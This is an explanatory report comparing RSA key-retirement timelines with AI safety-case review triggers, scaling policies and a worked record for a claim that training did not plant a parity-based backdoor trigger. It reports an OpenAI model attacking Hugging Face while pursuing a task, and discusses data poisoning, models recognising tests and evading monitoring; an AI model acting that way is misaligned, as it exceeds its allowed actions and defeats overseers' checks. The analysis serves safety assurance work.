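In the shelf-life formula, these assumptions make s equal to 0.43 OOM a year: 0.20 for computing, 0.03 for budgets and 0.20 for algorithms. In the central case for a measured training cost, s is 1.18 OOM a year. Cryptographers assumed that attackers' spending would grow slowly, but most of the growth in training compute has come from spending.

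The schedule turned out to be cautious. A team from France and the United States factored an 829-bit key in 2020, using 2,700 years of processor-core time according to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020). The growth formula gives about 4 × 10⁸ MIPS-years for a key of that size with 1999 methods. If a 2020 core ran about 10,000 million instructions a second, the team used about 3 × 10⁷ MIPS-years. On that assumption, better algorithms and software reduced the work by a factor of about 14 in 21 years, while Lenstra and Verheul had allowed for a factor of 16,000. The conversion is rough, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of about a thousand to explain the difference.

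Progress was slower than they assumed, and it was also uneven. *New Record Set for Cracking Encryption Keys* reports that the same team's 2019 records, for 795-bit numbers, took much less computing than expected from earlier records or Moore's law, because of better algorithms. Nadia Heninger, a member of the team, argues that researchers need to set records regularly to keep key-size recommendations up to date.

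### End dates for RSA

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) measures a key's strength in bits, where 80 bits means that the best known attack takes about 2⁸⁰ operations. NIST sets end dates for keys according to their strength. It disallowed new signatures with 1,024-bit RSA keys, which have a strength of 80 bits, after 2013. Its earlier guidance allowed a strength of 112 bits, that of a 2,048-bit RSA key, through 2030.

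A strength applies only to attacks of a stated kind. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* describes a September 2026 result in which the attacker can also send the key's owner billions of chosen numbers to process:

| RSA key | Factoring the key | With billions of queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 bits | 2⁸⁰ | 2⁶⁵ |
| 2,048 bits | 2¹¹² | 2⁹⁰ |
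| 3,072 bits | 2¹²⁸ | 2¹⁰⁵ |
| 4,096 bits | 2¹⁴⁴ | 2¹¹⁹ |

For a 2,048-bit key, the loss is 6.6 orders of magnitude, or more than nine years of fivefold annual growth. The attack works only on "textbook" RSA, which processes numbers without first adding fixed or random data, and a server can block anyone who sends that many queries. Data reuse broke the single-pass training bound in a similar way.

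*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), which NIST released on 27 October, sets out NIST's plan to deprecate RSA after 2030 and disallow it after 2035. According to Ivezic (2026), in *NIST IR 8547 Final*, the 2030 date covers every approved RSA key size. The main reason for the plan is that a large quantum computer could factor any practical RSA key, so longer keys wouldn't help. *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (Help Net Security, 2026) explains that data owners may still use a deprecated method, though they must assess the risk and decide whether to accept it, but may not use a disallowed method for the stated purpose.

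The dates also have to allow time to replace a method. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* reports that past transitions took 10 to 20 years from standard to full use. The most sensitive federal systems must therefore move earlier, by the end of 2030 for exchanging keys and the end of 2031 for signatures. The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA* adds that NIST meant 2030 to 2035 for lower-risk systems that are hard to update. An AI developer faces the same problem on a smaller scale. If a replacement safeguard takes two years to build, the developer has to start at least two years before the margin runs out.

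### The records of September 2026

The factoring record stood at 829 bits for six years and was then broken twice in 16 days. Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260, an 862-bit number, on 3 September 2026. Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, puts the strength of RSA-260 at 74 bits. Stephen Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, factored the 896-bit number RSA-896 with the company's model Claude on 19 September.

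Neither used a new algorithm. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* reports that Lu ran an improved version of CADO-NFS, the open-source program behind the 2020 record, on graphics processors (GPUs). Cognition's coding agent, Devin, helped write and tune the GPU code and organise the computation. The job took about 4,900 GPU-days, worth roughly $414,000. Lu estimates that the work made the sieving stage about ten times cheaper than in the best earlier public results. Since sieving took 3,813 of the GPU-days, the whole job became about eight times cheaper.

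Rzeczpospolita's *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI?* reports that the RSA-896 computation took ten days on up to 2,048 GPUs, or about 30 GPU-years. Claude helped Weis adapt the same program to GPUs, and Weis reported no significant speed-up in the algorithm.

Based on the growth formula, factoring a 1,024-bit key would take about 30 times as much computation as factoring RSA-896, or roughly 900 GPU-years. That is just over five months on 2,048 GPUs, and would cost about $32 million, scaling up from Lu's costs. These estimates assume the same software would work as well at the larger size, which nobody has shown, but they agree with Weis's warning that organisations with large data centres can now threaten such keys. The first practical threat has come 13 years after NIST's end date and about 25 years after Lenstra and Verheul's.

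AI agents at Google DeepMind, working with researchers in San Diego and France, have since found other ways to attack 1,024-bit RSA keys. RSA signatures normally include fixed padding, which is extra data that makes forgery harder. The Russian news report *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026) says the agents found that this padding gives no protection if an attacker controls about half or more of the signed block. The new attack takes 1,600 times less computation than the best earlier one, a drop of 3.2 OOM. A second method cuts the computation for each additional 1,024-bit key by a factor of about 30 when an attacker factors many together. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, notes that keys of 2,048 bits and longer remain secure.

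By the growth formula, factoring a 2,048-bit key is 3.5 × 10¹⁰ times as hard as factoring RSA-896 and would take about 10¹² GPU-years. If each GPU sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second in training, the Grok 4 run used about 40,000 GPU-years. An attacker with that much compute would fall short by 7.4 orders of magnitude. That gap would close in 10.6 years if training compute grows fivefold a year, or in 18.6 years if it grows 2.5-fold a year. A better factoring algorithm would shorten both periods, and a quantum computer could make them irrelevant.

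### An early revision

NIST said it would change its October timetable 37 days after releasing it. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that on 2 December 2026, three US government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in use. They described no immediate or widespread threat. The National Security Agency, one of the three, also told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move away from older encryption.

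The next day NIST (2026) called for urgent work to speed up the transition and re-evaluate its projections. It remains confident in its newer standards, most of which rely on lattice problems. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that NIST will publish a more aggressive timeline but has given no new dates.

Outsiders can't recalculate the margin because the discoveries behind the warning are not public. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda read the security agency's advice as a sign that 256-bit elliptic-curve keys, a widely used alternative to RSA, are broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst is less sure, since the agency's earlier guidance already called for larger curves. According to thezvi, in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would move away from P-256, one of the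 256-bit curves, before anyone had published an attack.

### Where keys and trained models differ

The designer of a key chooses L. Going from 1,024 to 2,048 bits makes factoring about a billion times harder, which offsets 13 years of fivefold annual growth in compute. The key owner's work rises only about eightfold. Even if the cost of an attack fell relative to budgets by 1.18 OOM a year, Lenstra and Verheul's method would give a key length of about 4,350 bits for 2036 instead of 2,900.

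Cryptographers can make a cipher harder to break by lengthening its key, but developers don't get to choose how hard it is for a network to learn to mislead an evaluator. A developer who calculates a margin of 2 orders of magnitude and wants 6 can train with less compute, keep certain data out of training, or rely on other evidence. The exception is a behaviour whose definition contains a random secret, because the secret can be made longer.

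Factoring also has public challenges that anyone can attempt. Anyone can check a record by multiplying two primes, and the challenge numbers increase in size, so researchers can test whether the work grows as the formula predicts. By the formula, RSA-896 should take 2.6 times as much work as RSA-260, and the GPU time was 2.2 times as much (though the two teams may have used different GPUs). Dangerous behaviours have no agreed measure of size, so researchers cannot run the same test on them. A failed attempt to train or elicit one may only mean that the researchers used a poor method.

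Even a good challenge can give late warning. The 829-bit record had stood for six years partly because nobody had put in the effort to break it. Emmanuel Thomé, who worked on that record, told Scientific American (*Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*) that he expected RSA-260 to take about three times as much computing, and called it certainly feasible. A capability that few people try to measure could go unnoticed for longer.

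Another difference is that examples of planning help a model learn to plan, whereas a program trained on a million factored keys is no better at factoring the next one if the owner chose that key's primes properly at random.

The AI developer has an easier task than the cryptographer in one respect. An attacker can store a message encrypted in 2026 and try to decrypt it in 2040, so the key has to withstand 2040 computing budgets if the message must still be secret then. A safety argument for a model that finished training in 2026 only has to hold for the 2026 training budget, unless someone trains the model further.

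## When company frameworks and European rules require a new assessment

NIST retires keys on calendar dates and moves those dates when it learns something new. AI companies have comparable rules for repeating their safety assessments, and at first tied these rules mainly to training compute. A review trigger is a condition that a developer sets in advance and that forces a reassessment. The companies wrote their triggers for tests of dangerous capabilities, so a developer who relies on a learning-hardness argument has to work out whether the same triggers would require a review of that argument in time.

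### Effective compute

A count of FLOP does not reflect improvements in methods. The early company policies therefore used effective compute, the compute that an older reference method would need to produce an equally good model. A run that uses 10²⁶ FLOP with methods three times as efficient as the reference has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

One way to estimate it is to train several small models with the reference method and plot their error in predicting text against compute. Extending the curve shows how much compute the reference method would need to match the new model's error. The estimate depends on the choice of reference method. It mostly reflects pretraining, since later training can make a model much more capable without making it better at predicting text.

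### The first triggers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in September 2023, counted both more compute and better algorithms as scaling. It called for new evaluations after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even partway through a training run, and every three months to account for improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Anthropic also committed to pause scaling or delay deployment if its safety procedures fell behind.

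OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a stricter multiple. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes its promise to evaluate every frontier model, including at each doubling of effective compute during training. Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 gave an interval of a sixfold increase in effective compute or three months of fine-tuning progress. The company planned to set the alarm level of its tests low enough that a model that had not triggered it would not become dangerous before the next round. *DeepMind’s “Frontier Safety Framework” is weak and unambitious* objected that the company had stated the sixfold interval only as an aim.

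At a given growth rate, each multiple corresponds to a length of time. The table uses the fivefold growth of raw compute, then the central and cautious rates for a measured training cost:

| Increase that triggers a review | Margin used up, OOM | At 5× a year | At 15× a year | At 50× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 0.30 | 5.2 months | 3.1 months | 2.1 months |
| Fourfold | 0.60 | 10.3 months | 6.1 months | 4.3 months |
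| Sixfold | 0.78 | 13.4 months | 7.9 months | 5.5 months |

Effective compute keeps growing while evaluators work. At 15× a year, it grows by about 25% in a month, so if a new assessment starts after sixfold growth and takes a month, the buffer must be about 7.5×.

These times describe growth between generations of models, but compute builds up much faster within a single run. A run that uses compute at a steady rate for 100 days doubles its total between day 25 and day 50, and again between day 50 and day 100. A rule that required a new assessment only at each doubling would therefore require none between day 50 and the end of the run.

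### What replaced the fixed multiples

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* split the assessment into a preliminary and a comprehensive one. Anthropic would routinely check whether effective compute had grown more than fourfold, or six months had passed, since the last comprehensive assessment. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post criticizing the change, argued that "routinely" was too vague and that Anthropic should commit to a comprehensive assessment at least every six months.

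The post also criticized earlier tests for failing to bring out everything the models could do. An Anthropic employee agreed that the shortfall was significant, but said the models were so far below the danger thresholds that better testing was unlikely to have shown them crossing one. This argument depends on the distance between the models and the thresholds, so it gets weaker as models become more capable.

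Anthropic (2026) last updated its Responsible Scaling Policy on 26 May. The policy's third version centres on Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes with some redactions and aims to submit to outside reviewers. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, an outsider's summary, Anthropic must publish a discussion of the changed risks whenever a new model is "significantly more capable" than those in the previous report. Unlike a fourfold rule, this requirement covers gains from reinforcement learning. But somebody has to use tests to judge whether a model is significantly more capable, and a learning-hardness argument is supposed to help in cases that tests miss.

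OpenAI's revision of April 2025 ties assessments to deployment. It requires them for new frontier models before release, for internal agents that are substantially more capable than earlier ones, and for existing models whose conditions of use change so much that the old report no longer applies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* explains that the company had until then thought its models safe to deploy because of their limits, and that stronger models would need safeguards requiring more planning. Google DeepMind's revision of February 2025 replaced the sixfold figure with a promise of regular evaluations, plus extra ones for models that might show an exceptional jump. Its latest version dates from April 2026, and *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises it for still relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

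The companies have said little about why they abandoned the multiples. The most likely reason is that training compute had become a poorer guide to what a model can do. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) observed that companies were turning to reasoning at the time of use because larger pretraining runs seemed to bring smaller gains.

New triggers based on changes in the model suit a period of fast progress better than those based on a fixed schedule. The third version of Anthropic's framework has a threshold for AI that compresses two years of progress into one. Suppose automation did this for research on methods, raising the yearly gain from 3× to 9×. Effective compute would then grow 45× a year, and a six-month interval would cover a 6.7-fold increase instead of the current 3.9-fold. A trigger set at a fourfold increase would be reached in about four and a half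 months instead of six.

### OpenAI's reviews between research and release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages. During research, the model runs in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. OpenAI tests the model's alignment before staff can use it more widely, then monitors its behaviour closely. For public release, OpenAI adds protections against misuse and misalignment at a larger scale. The model must pass a safety review before each new stage.

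These reviews happen when more people or systems get access to the model, which is when a mistake would matter more. They don't depend on any estimate of effective compute. But a model that stays in one stage doesn't trigger them, and a public model has no later stage to reach.

OpenAI has also proposed an earlier check. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that a developer should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases as a goal the company is still working towards. A check before the run continues is useful for an argument about rare behaviours, because the developer already knows the planned number of attempts and can calculate the margin for it.

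An incident and a test result prompted the most consequential reassessment of the summer. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that an OpenAI model had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source models, while trying to complete a task. OpenAI paused some of its work and tightened its controls. Internal tests also suggested that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the framework's critical level for cyber capability. By 18 August OpenAI had paused Astra's workloads and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It also said it wanted to revise the framework.

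### The European threshold and the Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model is capable enough to pose systemic risks if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers of such models have extra safety duties. The European Commission can also designate models below this threshold, and can change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

The threshold of 10²⁵ operations no longer singles out the few largest training runs. GPT-4 exceeded it by a factor of two in 2023, and Grok 4 by a factor of 50 two years later. The largest data centre of December 2025 could perform 10²⁵ operations in about 17 hours.

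Better training methods have also made the threshold too high for some capable models. If they have cut the compute needed to match a given model by a factor of three each year since GPT-4's release in March 2023, a developer could now match GPT-4 with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a thirtieth of the threshold. Raising the threshold as training budgets grow would make this problem worse. The Chinese news article *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (IT之家) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many used far less. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have missed these models, which include some of the most capable available.

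Under a second compute rule, set out in Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model counts as the provider of a new model if the modification used more than a third of the original's training compute. That threshold is too high to reliably catch modifications that make a rare behaviour common, since a few hundred training examples were enough to do this in one of Qu's experiments.

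The duty to update an assessment comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, also published in July 2025. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. A signatory gives the EU's AI Office a Model Report, in which it explains why it considers the model's systemic risks acceptable. The company must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification has been materially undermined.

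The Code lists several examples of what can require a new assessment. Further training, new tools or more compute at the time of use may have changed what the model can do. People may be using it in a materially different way, or a serious incident may have involved this model or a similar one. Other developments may cast doubt on the original evaluations or suggest that the risk assessment was materially inaccurate. If the developer itself changes the model, it must complete the new assessment before making the changed version available.

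Signatories also update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months. If effective compute grows 15× a year, it grows fourfold in almost exactly that time. But the six-monthly duty doesn't apply to a model that hasn't changed since the last report. For such a model, the AI Office would learn that a hardness assumption had failed only through the clause about an undermined justification.

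The Code also asks developers to run lighter evaluations between full assessments, at points they choose. The points can depend on time, training compute, stage of development or who has access, so a developer could keep a compute trigger and add others.

### The proposal to use perplexity

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a pretrained model predicts the next token in text that it has not seen. If the model gives the correct token probability pᵢ at position i, the log-perplexity over n tokens is

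−(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ

This is the same quantity as pretraining loss, and lower is better. On OpenAI's internal code, Pachocki's test text, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. If the logarithms are natural, the geometric mean probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 40%, then 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, where that probability is about 50%, but doesn't know what they will be.

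Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not pass a limit until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring models, such as finding a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki proposed no value for the first limit and no date.

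Perplexity has an advantage over raw compute because a better pretraining method lowers it even when the budget stays the same. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes an employee of the evaluation organisation METR who prefers perplexity because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency. Pachocki thinks that AI systems could bring a sudden series of advances in pretraining as early as 2027. A limit on perplexity would still apply to models trained with those advances, whereas a limit on FLOP would not slow them.

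Comparing scores between companies is difficult, as Pachocki acknowledges, because developers use different test texts and divide text into tokens differently. A tokenizer that fits 10% more text into each token raises the loss per token by about 10% for the same predictive ability, so 0.80 becomes 0.88. That change is as large as the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Zvi reports a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. Nobody knows the lowest achievable loss either. Pachocki expects small improvements in perplexity near that minimum to bring larger gains in ability, which would make it hard to choose a safe limit.

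The most serious weakness is that perplexity doesn't register what happens after pretraining. Pachocki lists this among the measure's challenges. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply on 4 December and made the same weakness central to his case against relying on loss alone. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared losses with scores on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. IT之家 gives the figures for OpenAI's models:

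| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, about a year and a half of progress at the index's usual pace, but the loss hardly changed. Three successive Claude Sonnet models also had almost equal losses, with scores of 130, 133 and 140.

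Kaplan also warns that developers would find ways to game a measure once it became a limit. They would have reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can directly teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. Anthropic's recent models offer some support for this concern. Its automated misalignment score falls from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, so limiting pretraining might leave developers using models that behave worse. Kaplan cautions that the larger models are also better at recognising a test, which could explain some of the difference. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to another of Anthropic's objections, that developers could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

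Kaplan would combine several measures, including benchmarks taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and tracking of how much AI speeds up research. Kaplan also suggests placing outside auditors inside companies and waiting before using a frontier model to develop its successor. Combining measures is a better basis for pacing development than loss alone, because o3 would have shown up in the benchmarks. Pachocki also proposed using other measurements alongside perplexity, so the disagreement with OpenAI is narrower than it may look.

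### Changes that neither measure detects

Compute and perplexity describe the model and its training run. Both can stay almost constant while the difficulty L of learning one particular behaviour changes, and that change can make a learning-hardness argument fail.

A compute trigger is too coarse. Using every training example twice at most doubles the compute, which would not set off a fourfold trigger, but it can reduce the compute needed to find a hidden direction by eight orders of magnitude. Teaching a model the 14-bit parity through written steps would take only about two billionths of Grok 4's compute budget. Effective compute would not reveal the change either, because it averages over everything the model predicts.

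The same averaging can hide a rare behaviour from a perplexity limit. Suppose one token in a million of the test text depends on a secret parity. Learning the parity cuts a model's loss on each such token from 0.69, the loss from guessing, to zero. This lowers the overall log-perplexity by only 0.0000007, but published values have just two or three decimal places.

Refuting a hardness assumption changes the reasons for believing a bound, but it doesn't change the model. A model that finished training in September 2026 had the same effective compute and perplexity after the refutation of ETH as before it. A calendar trigger would eventually prompt another review, but with reviews every six months, the average delay after a change at a random date would be three months.

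Of these rules, the Code's clause on an undermined justification fits best, because it covers the reasons for an assessment and can apply even if the model hasn't changed. It takes effect only once the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that something is wrong. A company that never wrote down which assumption its argument depends on could read about a refutation of that assumption without realising that its own report needs an update.

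## One argument dated and given a review schedule

Safety engineers reduce the risk of missing such a finding by writing down, next to each claim, what would undermine it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that engineers in industries such as aerospace and nuclear power develop a safety case alongside the system and keep it current until the system is retired. Engineers call a case that nobody updates "shelf-ware". Feakins and colleagues criticise much of the work on AI safety cases for concentrating on the moment of deployment.

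### How engineers keep a case valid

A learning-hardness argument is one kind of inability argument, which claims that a model cannot cause the harm in question. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual kind, in which evaluators test the model by fine-tuning it on tasks that stand in for the dangerous one and show that it still fails. The argument also needs the premise that the model will stay incapable throughout a stated deployment window. Developers can support this premise by forecasting capabilities from training compute and showing a margin of safety. Extending the window requires a new assessment, and auditors should revoke approval as soon as evidence invalidates the case.

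Few researchers expect inability arguments to last. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on them but later ones mostly would not. By August 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues thought these arguments would probably no longer work for the most capable systems (*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, 2026). *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives a reason. Google DeepMind had argued that a model lacked the stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm, but developers work to improve many of the underlying abilities because those abilities make models useful. The review asks developers to justify how long a case remains valid and state what observations would invalidate it.

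A claim about a random secret avoids part of this problem, because developers have no commercial reason to teach a model the secret. The claim still needs a list of the conditions it depends on. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tried listing such conditions for a fictional company, RobotCorp, that wants an AI agent to write code for its robots. Their safety claim lasts three months and applies to one combination of model version, supporting software and permissions. If any of these changes, the agent may propose code but not merge it until the company has repeated its validation. When the team withdrew an assumption taken from Google DeepMind's case, they left it in the document, marked as withdrawn, so later readers can see why the argument changed.

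Engineers use the term "defeater" for a finding that would undermine a claim. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends searching for defeaters systematically and recording the search as part of the case. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe the opposite of the claim, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. A tester who made a model respond to a secret trigger would rebut the claim that it has none. Discovering that the training data had revealed the secret would only undercut the claim, but the developer would have to stop relying on the claim either way.

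UL 4600, a standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, adds regular measurement. Its third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), requires safety performance indicators. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) defines an indicator as a measured quantity with a threshold, attached to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the engineers have to revise the case. Indicators can be lagging, such as collisions, where the harm has already happened, or leading, such as pedestrians that a single sensor failed to detect.

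In *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) note that lagging indicators alone don't satisfy UL 4600. They warn that a claim can be false while its indicators look normal, so they propose further indicators to count how often this happens.

Safety cases based on theory about training are rare. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) describe theirs as the first detailed sketch to use such theory as its central evidence. They argue that a model trained to do well in a suitable debate game will be mostly honest, and that continuing to train it during deployment keeps the argument valid. Continued training weakens a learning-hardness argument, however, because it adds to the training budget and can break the conditions of the bound.

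### The record

Suppose an attacker may have planted examples in a developer's training data to give the model a secret trigger. The trigger may have several conditions, but one is that an odd number of 14 secret features are present, out of 1,000 features that each input either has or lacks. The developer claims that training did not teach the model this trigger. The hidden-parity calculation gave a margin of 4.8 OOM for this case. A full record could look like this:

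| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Training did not teach the model a trigger that depends on the parity of 14 secret features out of 1,000 |
| Models covered | The 2026 model, and later ones that the developer trains by the same recipe |
| Not covered | A model that works out the secret from examples in its prompt |
| Bound and source | ½τ²D queries for SQ methods, with D = 1.05 × 10³¹, from Edelman and colleagues |
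| Compute needed | 3D = 3.1 × 10³¹ FLOP, a heuristic conversion from queries |
| Assumptions | The attacker chose the 14 features at random, and the features vary like independent coin flips |
| Training conditions | Random starting weights, fresh examples, large batches with coarsely rounded gradients, no written intermediate steps |
| Budget | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, counting every training stage and any teacher model |
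| Margin | 4.8 OOM against reliable learning, 2.8 OOM to rule out even a 1% chance |
| Growth rates | 0.70 OOM a year for budgets alone, 1.18 with better methods |
| Runs out | Late 2033 at 0.70, end of 2030 at 1.18 |
| Next review | February 2029 at the latest |
| Owner | A named manager with the authority to delay the next training run |
| Findings that void it | A failed assumption or training condition, a flaw in the proof, or a model that responds to such a trigger |

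The budget entry is cautious. The planted examples would be a small part of the training data, so the run would spend only a small part of its compute on them. The developer doesn't know how small that part would be, so the entry includes the compute for the whole run.

The condition about written steps is the hardest to check. The attacker knows the secret and could plant worked examples that reveal it one feature at a time. The developer can't search for these directly without knowing which features matter. The practical check is to trace where the data came from. If the developer can't do that, the claim has little value, however large its margin.

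The margin doesn't count as a safety performance indicator because it is calculated, not measured, but the developer can measure some of the quantities behind it. It can compare the planned budget of each new run with the forecast, which is about 1.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP for February 2029. Engineers can log batch sizes and gradient precision, and can use each new recipe to train small models on small hidden parities. If the compute needed to learn the parities rises much more slowly than the number of candidate subsets, the recipe is probably outside the class that the bound covers.

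These are all leading indicators. A lagging indicator would be little use, because the first sign of a working trigger might be an attack. Even these could all look normal while the training data contained planted steps.

### Setting the review date

The review has to come early enough for the developer to prepare other assurance before the margin becomes too small to trust. Let u be the uncertainty in the margin, in OOM, and s the fastest plausible growth. After t years the margin is m − st, and by the time the replacement is ready it will have shrunk further. The latest safe moment to start is when

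m − s × (t + lead time) = u

where the lead time is the number of years that preparing the replacement takes. Solving for t gives the review rule:

t = (m − u)/s − lead time

In the record above, m is 4.8 OOM. Subtracting 1 OOM for uncertainty leaves 3.8 OOM, and one year is set aside for preparation. If training compute grows by 1.18 OOM a year, the review is due after 3.8/1.18 − 1 = 2.2 years, in February 2029. If it grows by 0.70 OOM a year, the review is due after 4.4 years, in spring 2031.

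The record uses the faster rate because the conversion from queries to FLOP is only a heuristic, and new designs may need less compute for each query. The slower rate would be right if the whole calculation were proved. The allowance of 1 OOM covers errors of limited size, such as a conversion that is wrong by a factor of ten, but not a broken training condition, which might reduce the margin by any amount.

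Each further order of magnitude of uncertainty brings the review forward by about ten months, and an extra year of preparation brings it forward by a year. Developers are likely to underestimate the preparation time. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) warn of this planning fallacy in the checklist in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, and give the example of a team that doubles its time estimate after consulting engineers at another company. A two-year lead time would move the review to February 2028.

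The acceptable risk matters even more. If the safety case has to rule out a 1% chance that the model learned the secret, the margin is 2.8 OOM and the review is due in June 2027, so the record should state the acceptable risk next to the date.

A result of zero means that the developer must start preparing other assurance today. If t is negative, the start date has already passed, and what to do next depends on whether any usable margin remains:

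- If m is still above u, the argument holds for the current model, but it may fail before its replacement is ready. The developer should start work on the replacement at once and limit the next run so that the margin stays above u.
- If m is at or below u, the developer should stop relying on the argument for new decisions and use other evidence or safeguards.

With a 1% limit on the risk and a two-year lead time, t is 1.8/1.18 − 2, or about −0.5 years. If the developer kept its training budget at its present level, only better methods would reduce the margin, at 0.48 OOM a year, and t would rise to about 21 months. For a secret of only 12 features, the margin is 1.1 OOM and t is −0.9 years. Freezing the budget would barely help in that case, because better methods alone would use up the 0.1 OOM left after the lead time in less than three months.

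Delaying a release is another way to gain time. OpenAI reports that it has held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed longer to meet its safety standards. A delay helps only if the developer uses it to gather other evidence, because waiting doesn't change what the model has already learned.

The review date matters only for later models. Unless somebody trains the 2026 model further, only a finding about the bound or about how the developer trained that model can undermine the claim.

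### Three changes to the training run

Suppose that, soon after completing the record, the owner learns that the developer is changing the recipe or using a larger budget. The table shows what each change would do on its own:

| Change | Margin, OOM | Review | Can the claim stand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 | February 2029 | Yes |
| Tenfold larger run | 3.8 | April 2028 | Yes |
| Second pass over all the data | 4.5 on paper | Immediately | Only on weaker evidence |
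| Written intermediate steps | −8.7 | Immediately | No |

The tenfold larger run changes only the number, using up 1 OOM and moving the review ten months earlier. If the same run took place in spring 2028, the review date wouldn't move, because fivefold yearly growth already predicts a run of that size by then. An owner who checked only the run's size would raise a false alarm, so the right comparison is between that size and the forecast.

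A second pass over the data doubles the compute, which adds 0.3 OOM and would move the date by only three months. More seriously, the theorem no longer covers the run. Its bound assumes that each gradient is close to the average over all possible examples, but by the second pass the weights have already adapted to the training examples, so the gradient can differ from that average.

The claim is probably still true, because the known benefit of reusing data doesn't extend to parities. The developer can keep the claim as supporting evidence, but a safety case shouldn't depend on it alone until somebody extends the proof to repeated data. Increasing u wouldn't solve this, since nobody knows how many OOM to add for a missing proof. If the record had used the single-pass bound for a hidden direction, a second pass could have invalidated the claim.

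Written steps hardly affect the budget, but they void the parity claim because they cut the compute needed to learn the trigger to roughly 10¹⁸ FLOP. This removes the reason for believing that training couldn't have taught the model the trigger, although the model may still not have learned it, since the attacker's examples might be too few. The owner should mark the claim as withdrawn, tell everyone whose decisions relied on it, and look for other evidence, such as by testing the model on inputs from the suspect data.

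### The objection to exact dates

A date such as February 2029 arguably looks far more reliable than the estimates behind it. The growth rate is a forecast, the conversion to FLOP is a heuristic, and the owner chose the 1 OOM allowance by judgment. Safety engineers have run into the same problem with probabilities. The RobotCorp case has a target of less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of unacceptable harm over three months, and one of the defeaters it lists is that nobody derived that target.

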